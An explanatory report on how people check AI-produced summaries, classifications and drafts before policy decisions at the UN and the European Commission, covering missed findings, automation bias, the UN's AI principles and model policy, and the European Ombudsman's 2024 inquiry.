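# Human review of AI outputs before policy decisions in international organisations

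## What it means for a person to review an AI finding before a decision

International organisations, such as the United Nations (UN), the World Bank and the European Union (EU), are bodies that governments set up by treaty to act together. Their staff now use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise public consultations, sift research, draft reports and forecast crises. Their rules generally require a person to check the AI output before anyone acts on it.

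An AI finding is anything an AI system produces as a basis for a decision, such as a summary, classification, forecast, extracted fact or draft conclusion. In human review, a person checks one AI finding against its sources or other evidence and has the power to change or reject it. Human oversight is broader and includes deciding whether to use a system at all, monitoring it, reviewing its findings, overriding it and switching it off. A named official who signs off a document or decision formally takes responsibility for it, but can do so without having reviewed anything in it.

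### From the archive to the vote

In an invented case, an aid agency plans to replace food parcels with cash in a drought-stricken province, asks for comments, and gets 400 letters. Fifty of them warn that cash will push up the price of food. Traders wrote 24 of those and village groups wrote 26, often in words like "the shop has only so much rice". An AI system sorts the letters and picks out 40 as price warnings. Thirty of the 40 do warn about food prices, including all 24 from the traders and six from the village groups. The other ten concern fuel or school fees. The summary contains one line on the subject, "40 submissions, mostly from traders, warn of higher food prices", with a link to each of the 40 letters.

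The analyst who reads that line can find the ten wrongly included submissions by opening all 40 links. The 20 village letters that the system missed are still in the archive, but the summary doesn't link to them. She opens four links, finds no errors, and writes to her director: "Some traders fear price rises (40 of 400 submissions)."

The director has a sentence and a number. He can ask whether 40 is a lot or ask to see the summary, but the links are gone, and he won't know that software did the sorting unless the analyst mentioned it. He signs a paper for the governing body, the assembly of member governments that takes the decision. It reads: "The consultation showed broad support, with reservations among traders."

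The sentence the delegates read no longer includes even the number, so they can only compare it with what they know from elsewhere. One of them may have heard from the villages herself and could ask the agency's staff for the letters, but nobody does, and the body votes for cash. Village groups, whom the programme exists to help, had sent more of the warnings than the traders had.

Each person in this chain fairly described the page they had, but each version was shorter and worded with more certainty than the one before. The chain lacked traceability, which is the ability to follow a finding back to the passages, data and processing steps behind it.

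### False findings and missed findings

A false finding is one that the system's sources do not support, such as the letter about school fees filed as a warning about food. A missed finding is something relevant in the sources that the system leaves out, such as the letter about the rice. Missed findings can also cause false ones. The claim that the warnings came "mostly from traders" is based on genuine letters, but it is untrue of the 50 real warnings because the system missed others.

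Precision is the share of the items the system selected that are relevant, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of the relevant items that the system selected, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines precision as |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |Ŝ| and recall as |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |S*|, where S* is the set of items that belong and Ŝ is the set the system returned. Only the denominators differ, which matters to a reviewer because the 40 selected letters are on the analyst's desk, but nobody knows how many relevant letters there are until someone has gone through the archive.

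A person who reads only the AI output can catch some false findings, such as percentages that don't add up or a ministry with the wrong name. A plausible falsehood will get through, but it is at least on the page for someone to doubt. An omission leaves no text to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Every sentence of a summary can be correct while a decision or a condition is missing, and only a reader who already expected to see it will notice.

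Chen and colleagues measured this asymmetry using AI models as reviewers. The models checked lists of acceptable answers in which the researchers had planted errors, and they caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After the researchers subtracted false alarms on clean lists, the models' detection rate for missing items was hard to distinguish from zero. The ratio can't be assumed to hold for people, but the reason for the asymmetry applies to them too. A reviewer only has to look at an added item to challenge it, but has to repeat the original search to find a missing one.

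Omissions are also common, at least in medicine, where researchers have counted them. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) reports that evaluations now find omission to be the most frequent failure in AI-written summaries of patient records. The paper's tool learns from clinicians' past summaries which sentences they tend to include, then lists those that an AI summary left out. Two clinicians reviewed its lists for 25 hospital admissions. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, not counting any the tool failed to list.

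Karkehabadi and colleagues built software to check whether a summary omits a given fact. It swaps that fact in the source for a plausible alternative and measures how far the probability that a language model assigns to the same summary falls. The probability should fall further if the summary covers the fact. Given one summary that omitted a fact and one that covered it, the detector ranked the omitting one as more suspect between 76% and 83% of the time, depending on the model. Chance would give 50%, and the best rival method they tried reached 64%. When they corrected for the effect of rewording, the detector's score fell to about 60%. A more basic limit is that someone must first name the fact to look for, and in the case of the village letters nobody knew which fact that was.

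Other failures come from the reviewer. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. The analyst would show this bias if she had spent a week in the province and heard village women worry about the rice, but still wrote "traders" because that was in the summary. This doesn't necessarily mean she is lazy. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is most likely with a system that usually works, because it is then rational to focus on something else.

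Rubber-stamping is approving an AI finding without checking it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Australia's Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019 compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had declared, and produced debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff had to validate the notices, but many passed them on without proper review, under targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. The EDPS argues that when people accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs off at the end. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

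### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues treat the purpose of oversight as reducing risk, and conclude that a person needs four things to do this: the power to change something, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which a dull or exhausting task can wear away), and intentions that fit the job. In an office that handles AI findings, these are quite ordinary requirements.

The reviewer needs access to the sources. Without them, she can only judge whether a finding sounds right. The system's own explanation is a poor substitute. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians, who chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation.

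Access to the letters is of little use to a reviewer who cannot read their language or doesn't realise that scarce rice means expensive rice. Competence therefore means knowing the subject and how the system tends to fail. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that shows people real system errors, so that they recognise them later. The EDPS adds that people who feel less qualified than a system hesitate to contradict it.

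Time also limits how much a reviewer can check. At ten minutes a letter, the analyst needs most of a day for the 40 linked letters and well over a week for all 400. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, wrote in the December 2024 *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative* that reviewers cannot repeat the whole of an AI system's reasoning without losing the efficiency that justified using it. Review is therefore nearly always partial, and someone has to choose what to check. Sterz and colleagues discuss the option of having reviewers form their own view before they see the output. If the analyst had first read 30 letters picked at random, which would take about five hours, she could have expected to find two of the village warnings.

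A reviewer who finds an error must also be able to act on it, and formal authority may not be enough. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the right to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so because they feared scrutiny from above. The Ombudsman concluded that allowing officials to depart from an AI suggestion may not be enough, and that working procedures should encourage them to do so.

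A record of what a reviewer checked helps the next reader judge how far to trust the review. The director would have learned more from "Opened 4 of 40 linked letters, none of the other 360" than from being told that a colleague had reviewed the summary. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes decision logs and a record of every override. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it. The obvious remedy is to ask for the same report when they accept a finding.

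Finally, someone has to answer for the result, because a person who expects to explain a judgement has a reason to take care over it. This works only if the other conditions hold. Philosophers usually say that moral responsibility depends on causing an outcome and understanding the situation well enough. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with a choice, and saw a weaker causal link to the crash. An organisation that names a reviewer but gives her no time, sources or authority gains little except someone to blame. The EDPS asks institutions to respond to failures by analysing root causes, and warns against scapegoating.

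### When to check

The analyst's job was to review an individual output before it moved on. The EDPS considers this the point when oversight can matter most, because a person can still stop the output from taking effect. For high-stakes decisions, its checklist calls for at least two people to judge independently. This is slow, and an organisation that uses AI because it has too much to read will be tempted to check less.

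It can check a sample instead. The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate, and wants the sample to include both positive and negative outcomes. For the consultation, that means also sampling the 360 letters that the system did not select. Ten per cent of these is 36 letters, which would take about six hours to read and would include two missed price warnings on average. Finding two would suggest that there are about 20 among all 360. The estimate is rough, and there is about a one in nine chance that the sample would contain no missed warnings. Even so, it gives the analyst some evidence about recall, which checking the 40 links cannot provide.

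Approval in advance covers the system rather than any individual finding. The agency could run the software on an old consultation that its staff had already sorted by hand, measure precision and recall, and decide whether the results are good enough for this use. A system that misses 40% of what matters should probably fail this test. The EDPS insists that reviewers should not have to make up for a bad system, and that a system should not be in use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Even if a system does well on an old consultation, its findings on a new one can be wrong, and a software update can make both the test and the staff's training obsolete.

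Correcting errors after a decision relies on audits, complaints and appeals. This suits decisions that someone can reverse, and it can improve the system for next time. It works less well for policy findings. A person refused a benefit knows about the refusal and can appeal, but a village group has no way of knowing that the system skipped its letter. By the time anyone finds the error, the governing body has voted and the agency has cancelled its food contracts.

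### Whose rules apply

In a national administration, the law may partly define what counts as human review. UK data protection law, for instance, treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that the person involved must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision before it is applied.

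EU institutions are in a comparable position because EU law binds them. Their data protection regulation covers every system that processes personal data, and the EU's AI Act adds duties for certain listed systems. The Ombudsman maintains that the principles of good administration apply even where the AI Act's detailed requirements do not. Institutions must give reasons for their decisions and base them on complete and accurate evidence. A summary with 60% recall would be unlikely to meet that standard. The EU's Court of Justice also forbids institutions from delegating wide policy discretion to other bodies. The Ombudsman has asked them to consider whether heavy reliance on powerful AI systems could breach that limit, though her question is not a court ruling.

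The UN is largely outside such law. Section 2 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) gives it "immunity from every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity. Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, have the same protection under a parallel convention, reprinted in the Union of International Associations' *International Associations Statutes Series*. The immunity exists because governments did not want any one country's courts to steer an organisation that belongs to all of them.

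A villager who believes a UN agency ignored her letter generally cannot sue it in her own country's courts. The staff's duty to check an AI finding comes from the agency's own policy and from commitments shared across the UN system, such as its principle of human oversight of AI. If those texts are vague about what a check involves, there is usually no statute or court ruling to clarify it.

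## The United Nations system's principles and model policy

The UN system consists of the Secretariat, funds and programmes such as the World Food Programme, and specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization. Their heads meet in the Chief Executives Board for Coordination, which the Secretary-General chairs. The Board can agree on common texts, but in practice each organisation has to write them into its own rules before they bind its staff. The Board has produced two such texts on AI, a set of principles in 2022 and a model policy in 2024. Both cover who is accountable for an AI system more fully than who should check an individual finding and what they should check it against.

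### The 2022 principles

The UN Chief Executives Board endorsed the principles in September 2022. According to its *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* page, UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, led the drafting with the Secretariat's technology office. They started from a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's General Conference had adopted in November 2021. The ten principles apply to every stage of a system's life and include doing no harm, sustainability and privacy.

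The United Nations system's principle that matters most for human review is "human autonomy and oversight". Under this principle, people must be able to decide whether to use an AI system in a particular situation and to override it. Decisions about life and death, or about people's fundamental rights, require human intervention.

The power to override suits systems that make decisions. If software refuses a refugee family a cash grant, a caseworker can see the refusal, read the file and reverse it. But most AI findings that reach policymakers are preparatory outputs, which inform a human decision rather than make one. A right to override only helps someone who has noticed that something is wrong. The analyst was free to change the summary of letters about food parcels, for example, but saw no reason to.

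The rule on life and death raises a similar difficulty. The switch from food parcels to cash could affect whether people eat, and a director and the delegates approved it, although none of them had read the letters. On a literal reading, their approval was human intervention. A stricter reading would require the people who intervene to have had a real chance to reach a different conclusion based on the evidence. An agency could adopt either reading in good faith, but the literal one takes much less work to follow.

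The power to decide whether to use a system at all gets less attention than the other two, but it is the only one that applies before the system produces output that could mislead. For example, an analyst who expects villagers to describe a price rise in unexpected words can read their letters herself and use the software only for the standard submissions from trade associations.

### The model policy

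The UN needed something more practical, if only because its use of AI was growing fast. UN bodies reported 406 AI projects in 2023 and 729 in 2024, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A task force under the Board's management committee took on drafting the policy. In *HLCM Task Force on the use of AI in the UN System*, the staff representatives Mohd Razali and Eales told their federation that the policy was meant to be "operational", so that organisations could use it to guide their own work with AI.

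The committee met in Bern on 3 and 4 October 2024. It had a companion paper on existing uses, the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024). The UN Chief Executives Board (2025) lists the adoption of a "Framework for a Model Policy" among the session's major outcomes. As its title suggests, the framework is a template that no organisation has to adopt.

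An organisation that adopts the model policy places each AI system at one of four risk levels, using the policy's criteria. It assesses the system's impact and reviews that assessment at least every 24 months. The head of entity, the most senior official, has specific duties, so the organisation can't leave the work entirely to its technology department. The people who test a system must be separate from those who developed it. The policy also covers traceability, the labelling of AI-generated material, quality control and complaints.

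Separating testers from developers helps because people who build a tool tend to test it on the cases they had in mind when they built it. A tester from the agency's country desk might have tried "the shop has only so much rice" and found that the software didn't recognise it as a price warning.

The impact assessment is useful too, but like any advance approval, it covers the system rather than its individual findings. The two years between reviews are also long enough for an organisation that distributes money annually to complete two funding rounds, perhaps with a different version of the software in each.

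The director in the food example would have learned from a label that software had sorted the letters, but not whether anyone had checked the result.

### Twelve country reports

A hypothetical case can show how far these provisions go. A UN fund has $30 million for maternal health, and its staff must recommend five of twelve countries to its board. Each country office sends a 60-page report, and an AI system condenses the 720 pages into six. On page 41 of one report, the country office mentions that the health ministry has stopped paying its midwives. The summary omits this but correctly describes the country's clinics as well equipped. A programme officer, working from the summary, recommends money for more equipment there.

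Suppose the fund has adopted the model policy unchanged. It first has to choose a risk level, which depends on how it describes the system. Described as a tool that shortens internal reports, the system sounds harmless, since it contains no patient records, only staff read its output, and a person writes the recommendation. The risk level would be much higher if the description included the tool's influence on which women will have a midwife when they give birth, and the possibility that a mistake might not come to light for a year.

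The second description is more convincing, because the risk comes from what people do with the summary. It also fits the 2022 principles, which give special treatment to decisions affecting life and fundamental rights. An office that wants to avoid paperwork will still prefer the first. The fund may also use the same software to shorten the minutes of staff meetings, where a low rating would be reasonable. It needs to rate each use separately, because one rating for the software would be too strict for the minutes or too lax for the midwives.

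Someone then has to check the summary. The head of the fund is accountable for the system and the testers examined it before its launch, but neither will read page 41 to check it. The programme officer is the obvious candidate, although she used the summary to avoid reading the reports. Quality control could mean a second look by her, an independent reading by a colleague or a manager's sign-off. These checks differ greatly in what they would catch, and the fund has to choose between them.

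It also has to decide what the reviewer should compare. The quickest check is to compare the recommendation with the summary, but this would find nothing wrong, because the recommendation follows from the summary. Comparing the summary with the reports would reveal the unpaid midwives, if the reviewer reads as far as page 41. At two minutes a page, she would need ten hours to read the reports for the five recommended countries and 24 hours, or three working days, for all twelve. Reading only the five would miss any country that lost its place because the summary left out its best argument, and three days seems reasonable for a decision about $30 million. Even then, she would need outside evidence, such as the ministry's payroll, to discover errors made by the country offices themselves.

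The fund could do a partial check with less work by sending each country office its half-page of the summary and asking what is missing. The offices know what they wrote, so they would quickly notice if an argument in their favour had been left out. They would have less reason to point out a missing problem, so this check can't replace reading the reports.

The complaints procedure would probably not help, because a pregnant woman who finds no midwife at her clinic is as unlikely as the villagers were to trace the problem to a summary.

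### A binding rule in peacekeeping

Individual departments and agencies can go further than the model policy and make their rules compulsory. The UN Department of Peace Operations did this with *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026), a detailed procedure that took effect on 1 June 2026. It binds the department's civilian staff, uniformed personnel, consultants and interns, as well as outside suppliers. Anyone who breaks it may face corrective measures or extra training.

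The procedure bans photorealistic AI images, video and sound, except in internal training materials. It allows clearly unrealistic content, such as cartoons, if staff label it, and technical edits, such as noise reduction, that don't mislead the viewer. The test is whether someone could reasonably take the content for a depiction of real people, places or events. If in doubt, staff must not use it.

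The strictest checks apply to sensitive subjects. Suppose a peacekeeping mission wants to publish an AI-drawn illustration of people fleeing a village, because photographs would put the survivors in danger. The office requesting the drawing must set out the risks and how it will limit them, explain why real images won't do, and state who is responsible for the content. It consults specialists in subjects such as human rights and removes any details that could identify people. The head of the mission must authorise the work before it starts. They must then review and clear the drawing before anyone publishes it, so a named official checks the individual output while it can still be stopped.

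The procedure also requires documented human rights due diligence, which means checking how a technology could harm people's rights before using it, and acting to prevent or repair that harm. The Secretary-General issued guidance on this for digital technology in 2024. The peacekeeping checklist for training materials reduces it to four headings: risks, necessity, mitigation and remedy. At the health fund, staff filling in the first heading would at least have to write down what happens to patients if the summary is wrong.

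The wording is looser for less sensitive material. The output of AI editing tools must undergo "human review and/or editorial control within each office". Because of the "or", an office could rely on its usual editor, who may never compare the edited version with the original. For automatic translations and subtitles, "human oversight is always needed". The procedure's list of definitions includes "disclosure" and "synthetic content" but not human review. A reviewer could therefore claim to have followed the rule after checking the French subtitles of an Arabic interview only for spelling mistakes. Without comparing them with the recording, the reviewer would not notice that a witness's "I heard" had become "I saw".

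The procedure doesn't cover AI used for analysis or data processing. Nor does it cover the drafting, editing and reviewing of written text, apart from its provisions on editing tools and subtitles. A mission's head must therefore approve an AI drawing of displaced people twice, while the procedure requires no check of an AI summary of 200 field reports about them, even though the summary seems more likely to influence where the mission sends its patrols. Other UN policies still apply to the summary.

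One reason may be that images are easier to regulate. The head of a mission can tell just by looking at a drawing whether people might mistake it for a photograph. Under a comparable rule for summaries, the reviewer would have to check each summary against its sources, which takes much longer.

### Rules elsewhere in the UN

The peacekeeping department is part of the Secretariat, and its references give some indication of the higher-level rules that existed in June 2026. They include the 2022 principles but not the 2024 model policy. The department also drew on the Secretary-General's bulletins, which apply to the whole Secretariat. It lists four, covering data protection, sensitive information, record-keeping and the use of computer systems. The oldest dates from 2004, and none is specifically about AI. The Secretariat's communications department was still preparing its own AI guidelines.

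The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Bulletins (SGBs)* page likewise lists no bulletin on AI for 2019 to 2024. This suggests that the Secretariat had no general, binding AI policy by mid-2026, although it could have issued one in another form.

UNHCR (2026), the UN refugee agency, reports that its Inspector General's Office is integrating the intake, registration and processing of complaints into an AI-based model. It expects this to protect some of its investigative capacity while resources are short.

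Investigators would need to read a sample of the complaints that the system files as minor, as well as those it marks as serious. The stakes are unusually high because people are supposed to go to a complaints office when the rest of the organisation has failed them.

### Has anyone checked compliance?

No published audit or inspection appears to have tested whether UN bodies follow their own AI rules. The closest is the *Evaluation of Digital Transformation in the United Nations Secretariat* (2026) by the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the Secretariat's internal watchdog. It covered 41 Secretariat entities from January 2020 to June 2025, excluding peacekeeping missions. Thirty-seven of the entities reported 1,217 digital initiatives, including a chatbot for official documents and forecasting tools. The evaluators looked at strategy, skills, funding and results, but not at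 whether staff checked what the AI tools produced.

Some of their findings are still relevant. Many tools came from enthusiastic staff and informal groups rather than from management instructions. One employee described a lab that met on Friday afternoons and relied on interns and the goodwill of colleagues. This approach works well for inventing useful tools, but it fits badly with the model policy, because a small informal group can't easily separate testers from developers, and the head of entity may not know that the tool exists.

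The organisations also collect little information that could reveal errors. OIOS studied 28 initiatives in depth and asked how their owners measured performance. The most common answers were user activity, for ten initiatives, and user feedback, for nine. Seven had no clear performance indicators. Measures of activity such as page views don't show whether a summary is right. User feedback is more informative but is unlikely to reveal omissions.

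An organisation has to know which AI systems it has before it can assign them risk levels, but it is unclear how many there are to check. OIOS classified about 1.5% of the initiatives, or roughly 18, as AI-assisted, while ITU's figure for the whole UN system was 729 projects. The two counts cover different organisations and kinds of work, and some of the tools that OIOS filed under data analysis may also use AI.

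Further reviews are planned, but none focuses specifically on AI. The Joint Inspection Unit is the only independent external body that oversees the whole UN system. Its programme for the year announced a review of digital transformation and carried over another on data governance, but included none devoted to AI (Joint Inspection Unit, 2026). OIOS planned to begin an evaluation of digital transformation in peacekeeping in 2026. The audits it published in September 2026 covered subjects such as records management and partnerships. UN agencies also have their own audit offices, which may have examined AI more closely.

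### Flexible principles or a minimum check

The UN Chief Executives Board's *Artificial intelligence* page describes the UN's approach to adopting AI as "mandate-led", and letting each body work out its own checks makes sense for good reasons. UN-Habitat, which works on cities, helped to develop a system that detects buildings in aerial photographs. A reviewer can check its output by looking at the photograph. The UN mission in Afghanistan and the UN Development Programme hired consultants to build a model that predicts how vulnerable people will be in different parts of the country. Reviewers cannot compare a prediction with the outcome until the outcome is known, and a forecast that releases humanitarian funds may leave only hours for review. UN evaluators have written AI principles for their own work.

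A single review procedure for all kinds of AI output would be either too vague to help or wrong for most of them. The peacekeeping rule can specify who clears what because it covers only one kind. A compulsory check can also turn into rubber-stamping when staff are under pressure, as happened with Australia's debt notices.

One argument for a fixed minimum is that the people affected generally can't take a UN agency to court, so they depend on its internal rules. Another is that the failures are much the same whatever the agency's mandate. For example, a summary can omit an inconvenient sentence whether the subject is landmines or midwives.

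There is also reason to be sceptical when offices say that their circumstances are unique, as they often told OIOS. Only half of the staff it interviewed about their digital tools had looked for similar projects elsewhere in the Secretariat. Many of those who looked found overlapping work, yet teams still went ahead on their own. Some of their reasons were sound, such as different technical requirements. But offices that build their own tools this readily will probably also want to design their own checks, and some will never do so.

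UN bodies need flexibility mostly in how they check AI findings and how much they check. A common rule could still require every body to record a few facts before an AI finding enters a decision paper: who checked it, which sources that person opened, how they looked for omissions and what they left unchecked. The health fund's paper might then read: "The programme officer read the reports of the five recommended countries. Nobody read the other seven." The board could decide whether that was good enough. An analyst of aerial photographs would write something quite different, which might take her a minute.

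Organisations across the system would need persuading to adopt even this minimum check. According to the Joint Inspection Unit's figures for 2017 to 2024, organisations accepted 72% of its recommendations for greater coherence and harmonisation and had implemented 74% of those they accepted, or about half of the total. For recommendations on control and compliance, the corresponding share was about two thirds. The two groups cover very different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive, but anyone proposing the check might do better to present it as a matter of internal control.

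## The European Commission's AI tools and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Commission drafts EU laws, enforces competition rules and handles complaints that national governments are breaking EU law. This work involves more text than its staff can comfortably read. In January 2024 the Commission published a communication, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Commission* (AI@EC), listing AI systems it was using, building or considering (European Commission, 2024). Unlike a UN agency, the Commission has an outside investigator, the European Ombudsman, who can ask how its staff check what such systems produce.

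The European Ombudsman cannot overturn a Commission decision, but she can request information and publish the answers. Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, opened inquiry SI/4/2024/MIK on 15 March 2024 with a letter titled *How the European Commission decides on and uses artificial intelligence*. She chose three tools from the list because of their importance to the right to good administration. Under this right, set out in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, EU institutions must handle people's affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time, and give reasons for their decisions. She asked eight questions, including how exactly people would verify the tools' output.

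### The three tools and the promised checks

Anyone can comment on planned or existing EU policies through the European Commission's "Have your say" portal, in any of the 24 official languages. In its July 2024 reply to the inquiry, the Commission described an in-house tool that would process hundreds of thousands of these comments. The tool would filter them by topic or key phrase, summarise and translate them, and perform "sentiment analysis". At a meeting with the European Ombudsman's staff that September, Commission officials said this meant determining whether a respondent broadly agreed or disagreed with a proposal. Commission staff would review the filtered comments by hand and compare them with the originals.

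For competition cases, the Commission planned to buy "eDiscovery" software to search the internal documents it obtains from companies. One case can produce millions of documents, and merger investigations have strict legal deadlines. Case handlers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses those labels to rank the rest. The ranking should improve as they label more. The Commission promised that staff would keep full control over how they assessed and used the evidence, but it did not tell the Ombudsman how far down the ranking they would read.

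The third tool, Complaints Handling with AI (CHAI), helps staff answer complaints about breaches of EU law. The Commission receives thousands of these complaints a year. CHAI searches sources such as court rulings, legislation and complaints closed between 2014 and 2023, matching by meaning rather than exact wording. It then suggests text for each issue in the complaint. The case handler gets links to the source texts, chooses among the suggestions and puts together a reply, which a superior must approve.

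O'Reilly had asked how the Commission would protect complaint handlers from automation bias. The Commission answered that having to select and combine suggestions would help them avoid it. This probably does make them read the suggestions, but they could choose the best of three paragraphs without checking whether any of them is right. Suppose a nurse complains that a member state won't recognise her diploma, and CHAI offers three paragraphs based on a 2016 reply to a similar complaint. If that reply misread the law, all three paragraphs will be wrong, and the links will lead to a genuine document that supports them.

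O'Reilly had warned in her letter against multiplying past mistakes in this way. The Commission, however, presented the reuse of earlier replies as an advantage because similar complaints would get consistent answers. Links to sources offer some protection against invented references, such as those later found in reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but they help less when a real source is mistaken.

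A small group in the Commission's internal market department tested CHAI on anonymised information from completed cases. This was sensible, since no live complaint depended on the result and testers could compare each draft with the reply staff had sent. They would first have to remove that reply from the archive, though, or CHAI could score well by finding it.

### A promise without a standard procedure

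The European Commission assured the Ombudsman that nobody would use the consultation tool's output "without human check". Later in the same reply, it acknowledged that it had no standard process for verifying AI tools or monitoring them in practice, although it was preparing guidelines on both. Each system owner, usually the department responsible for a tool, had to define its own verification process.

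These statements are compatible, because a department can check a tool's output without a Commission-wide procedure. But without some minimum standard, it is hard to know how much checking the promise required. Comparing three quotations with the originals counts as a human check, and so does spending a week reading contributions that the tool discarded. There is a case for letting system owners choose the check, since a search through company emails needs a different one from a draft letter. However, owners have often invested money and effort in the tool and may not look very hard for its failures.

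The question was also less hypothetical than the consultation tool's status suggested, because AI@EC already listed another system, Doris, as in service. Doris offered summaries and sentiment analysis, and had a dashboard for consultation responses. In August 2024, a month after the reply to the inquiry, a director in the Commission's Secretariat-General answered an enquiry about how consultations were analysed. In this letter, the European Commission (2024) wrote that large language models and other analytical techniques were "increasingly being used" internally alongside human analysts. It added that this combination ensured that AI-generated insights were validated, but did not explain how. The letter doesn't establish that language models were summarising consultations at the time, but it shows that the Commission assured the public that AI-generated insights were validated when it had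 no standard procedure for validating them.

### The contributions nobody opens

Comparing the selected contributions with the originals is a good way to catch false findings. For example, if 100,000 people comment on a farming law, an official might ask the tool for every contribution about water shortages. If it selects 2,000, she can read them all in about 67 hours, at two minutes each. If she finds that 200 are about floods or water bills, she can remove them and keep the 1,800 about water shortages.

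She never sees the other 98,000, so any that the tool missed will go unread, like the village letters about rice. The Commission pointed out that staff would always have access to the original contributions. They need that access to check the tool's work, but it doesn't help them decide which contributions to check. Reading all 100,000 would largely defeat the purpose of the tool and take about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two full-time officials.

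The official could instead draw 500 contributions at random from the unselected ones and read them in about 17 hours. If five concerned water shortages, she could estimate that the tool had missed 1% of the 98,000, or 980 contributions. Its recall would then be 1,800 / (1,800 + 980), or about 65%. This estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 320 to 2,270 missed contributions, which puts recall between 44% and 85%. Even if she found none in her sample, the tool could still plausibly have missed nearly 600.

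Random samples are also bad at finding rare arguments. If 50 people made the same point and the tool selected none of them, a sample of 500 would have only about a 22% chance of including even one. Rare arguments matter because a consultation is not a vote, and one engineer who notices that a definition would accidentally ban a safety device may be more useful than 1,000 people who support the law. To find such contributions, the official would need other methods, such as searching with different words or running a second tool and reading the contributions on which the two disagree.

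If the tool misinterprets a Maltese idiom, it may both mistranslate the contribution and file it under the wrong topic. An official who relies on the same translation will accept the wrong topic, so someone who reads Maltese needs to check part of the sample.

Sentiment analysis can mislead even when every label is correct. One respondent may reject a limit on pesticides because it is too strict, and another because it is too weak. Both disagree with the proposal, so a reviewer who compares the labels with the original responses will find no error. But policymakers who see a chart showing 60% disagreement could relax the limit when most of the critics wanted to tighten it. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the categories make sense before checking how the tool applied them.

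O'Reilly had also asked whether organised groups could use the tool to manipulate the apparent level of public support. The European Commission replied that it could detect suspicious patterns, such as an unusual number of similar answers. Similar answers can come from fake accounts, but also from real people, such as beekeepers who copy a letter from their association's website. If staff discount a group of similar answers without reading a sample, they may ignore people who took part honestly.

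In competition cases, the companies under investigation provide some protection against omissions, because they can see the evidence against them and want to point out overlooked documents that help their case. They have no reason to point out a damaging email that the software ranked too low, so the omissions that remain will tend to favour the companies. Lawyers who use this kind of software often run an elusion test, in which they check a random sample of the discarded documents. The Commission could do the same before it ends its review.

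In *Traceable by Design*, the academic researchers Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts topics from submissions to an EU call for evidence and lets readers trace them to the source text. They consider it unfeasible in practice to analyse such large collections by hand. The system, which is separate from the Commission's, would make it quicker to check for false findings, but not for missed ones.

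### What the Ombudsman concluded

O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, closed the inquiry in December 2024. The Commission had argued that its tools were "back office" systems that supported staff and did not replace them. O'Reilly accepted that the tools did not fully automate decisions, but thought the competition software and CHAI might "semi-automate" them by influencing people's choices. She was unsure that human oversight could completely solve this problem, because fully checking the tools' output would cancel out the time saved.

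The Commission's officials had also pointed out that replies to infringement complaints are not legally binding. But an individual can't force the Commission to take a government to court, so a mistaken reply may still end the chances of the nurse with the unrecognised diploma getting help from the Commission.

O'Reilly wanted staff to receive training on the errors AI systems make and on how to examine their output critically. She also wanted procedures that encourage disagreement rather than merely permit it. In an office with a backlog, a case handler might need ten minutes to approve CHAI's draft but two hours to research a different answer, which she then has to justify to a superior who has seen the usual answer many times. She is free to disagree, but doing so will make her look slow, so a manager who wants real review has to allow for those two hours when setting her workload.

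Disagreeing with AI drafts is useful for more than catching errors. The Ombudsman noted that effective oversight makes it possible to change and improve administrative practice. This is a particular concern with CHAI, which drafts from old replies and so will tend to repeat the Commission's existing position unless someone is willing to write a different reply.

The Commission did not have to follow any of this advice, which the European Ombudsman called "suggestions" in the title of *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission's use of AI*.

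### The limits on delegation

O'Reilly's legal argument about policy choices goes back to a 1958 Court of Justice ruling on scrap metal subsidies. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two bodies in Brussels run a scheme that subsidised scrap through a levy on steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The Court held that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers if their use could be strictly reviewed against objective criteria. However, an institution could not delegate wide discretion to make policy, because the other body's choices would then replace its own and responsibility would pass to that body.

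The European Ombudsman cited a later case, C-270/12, in which the Court applied this rule to a modern EU agency. EU law allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to restrict short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall, when financial markets were under threat. The United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court rejected that argument in 2014 because the legislation set precise conditions for using the power and courts could review whether the agency had met them. EU institutions may therefore delegate quite important tasks, provided the limits are clear enough to enforce.

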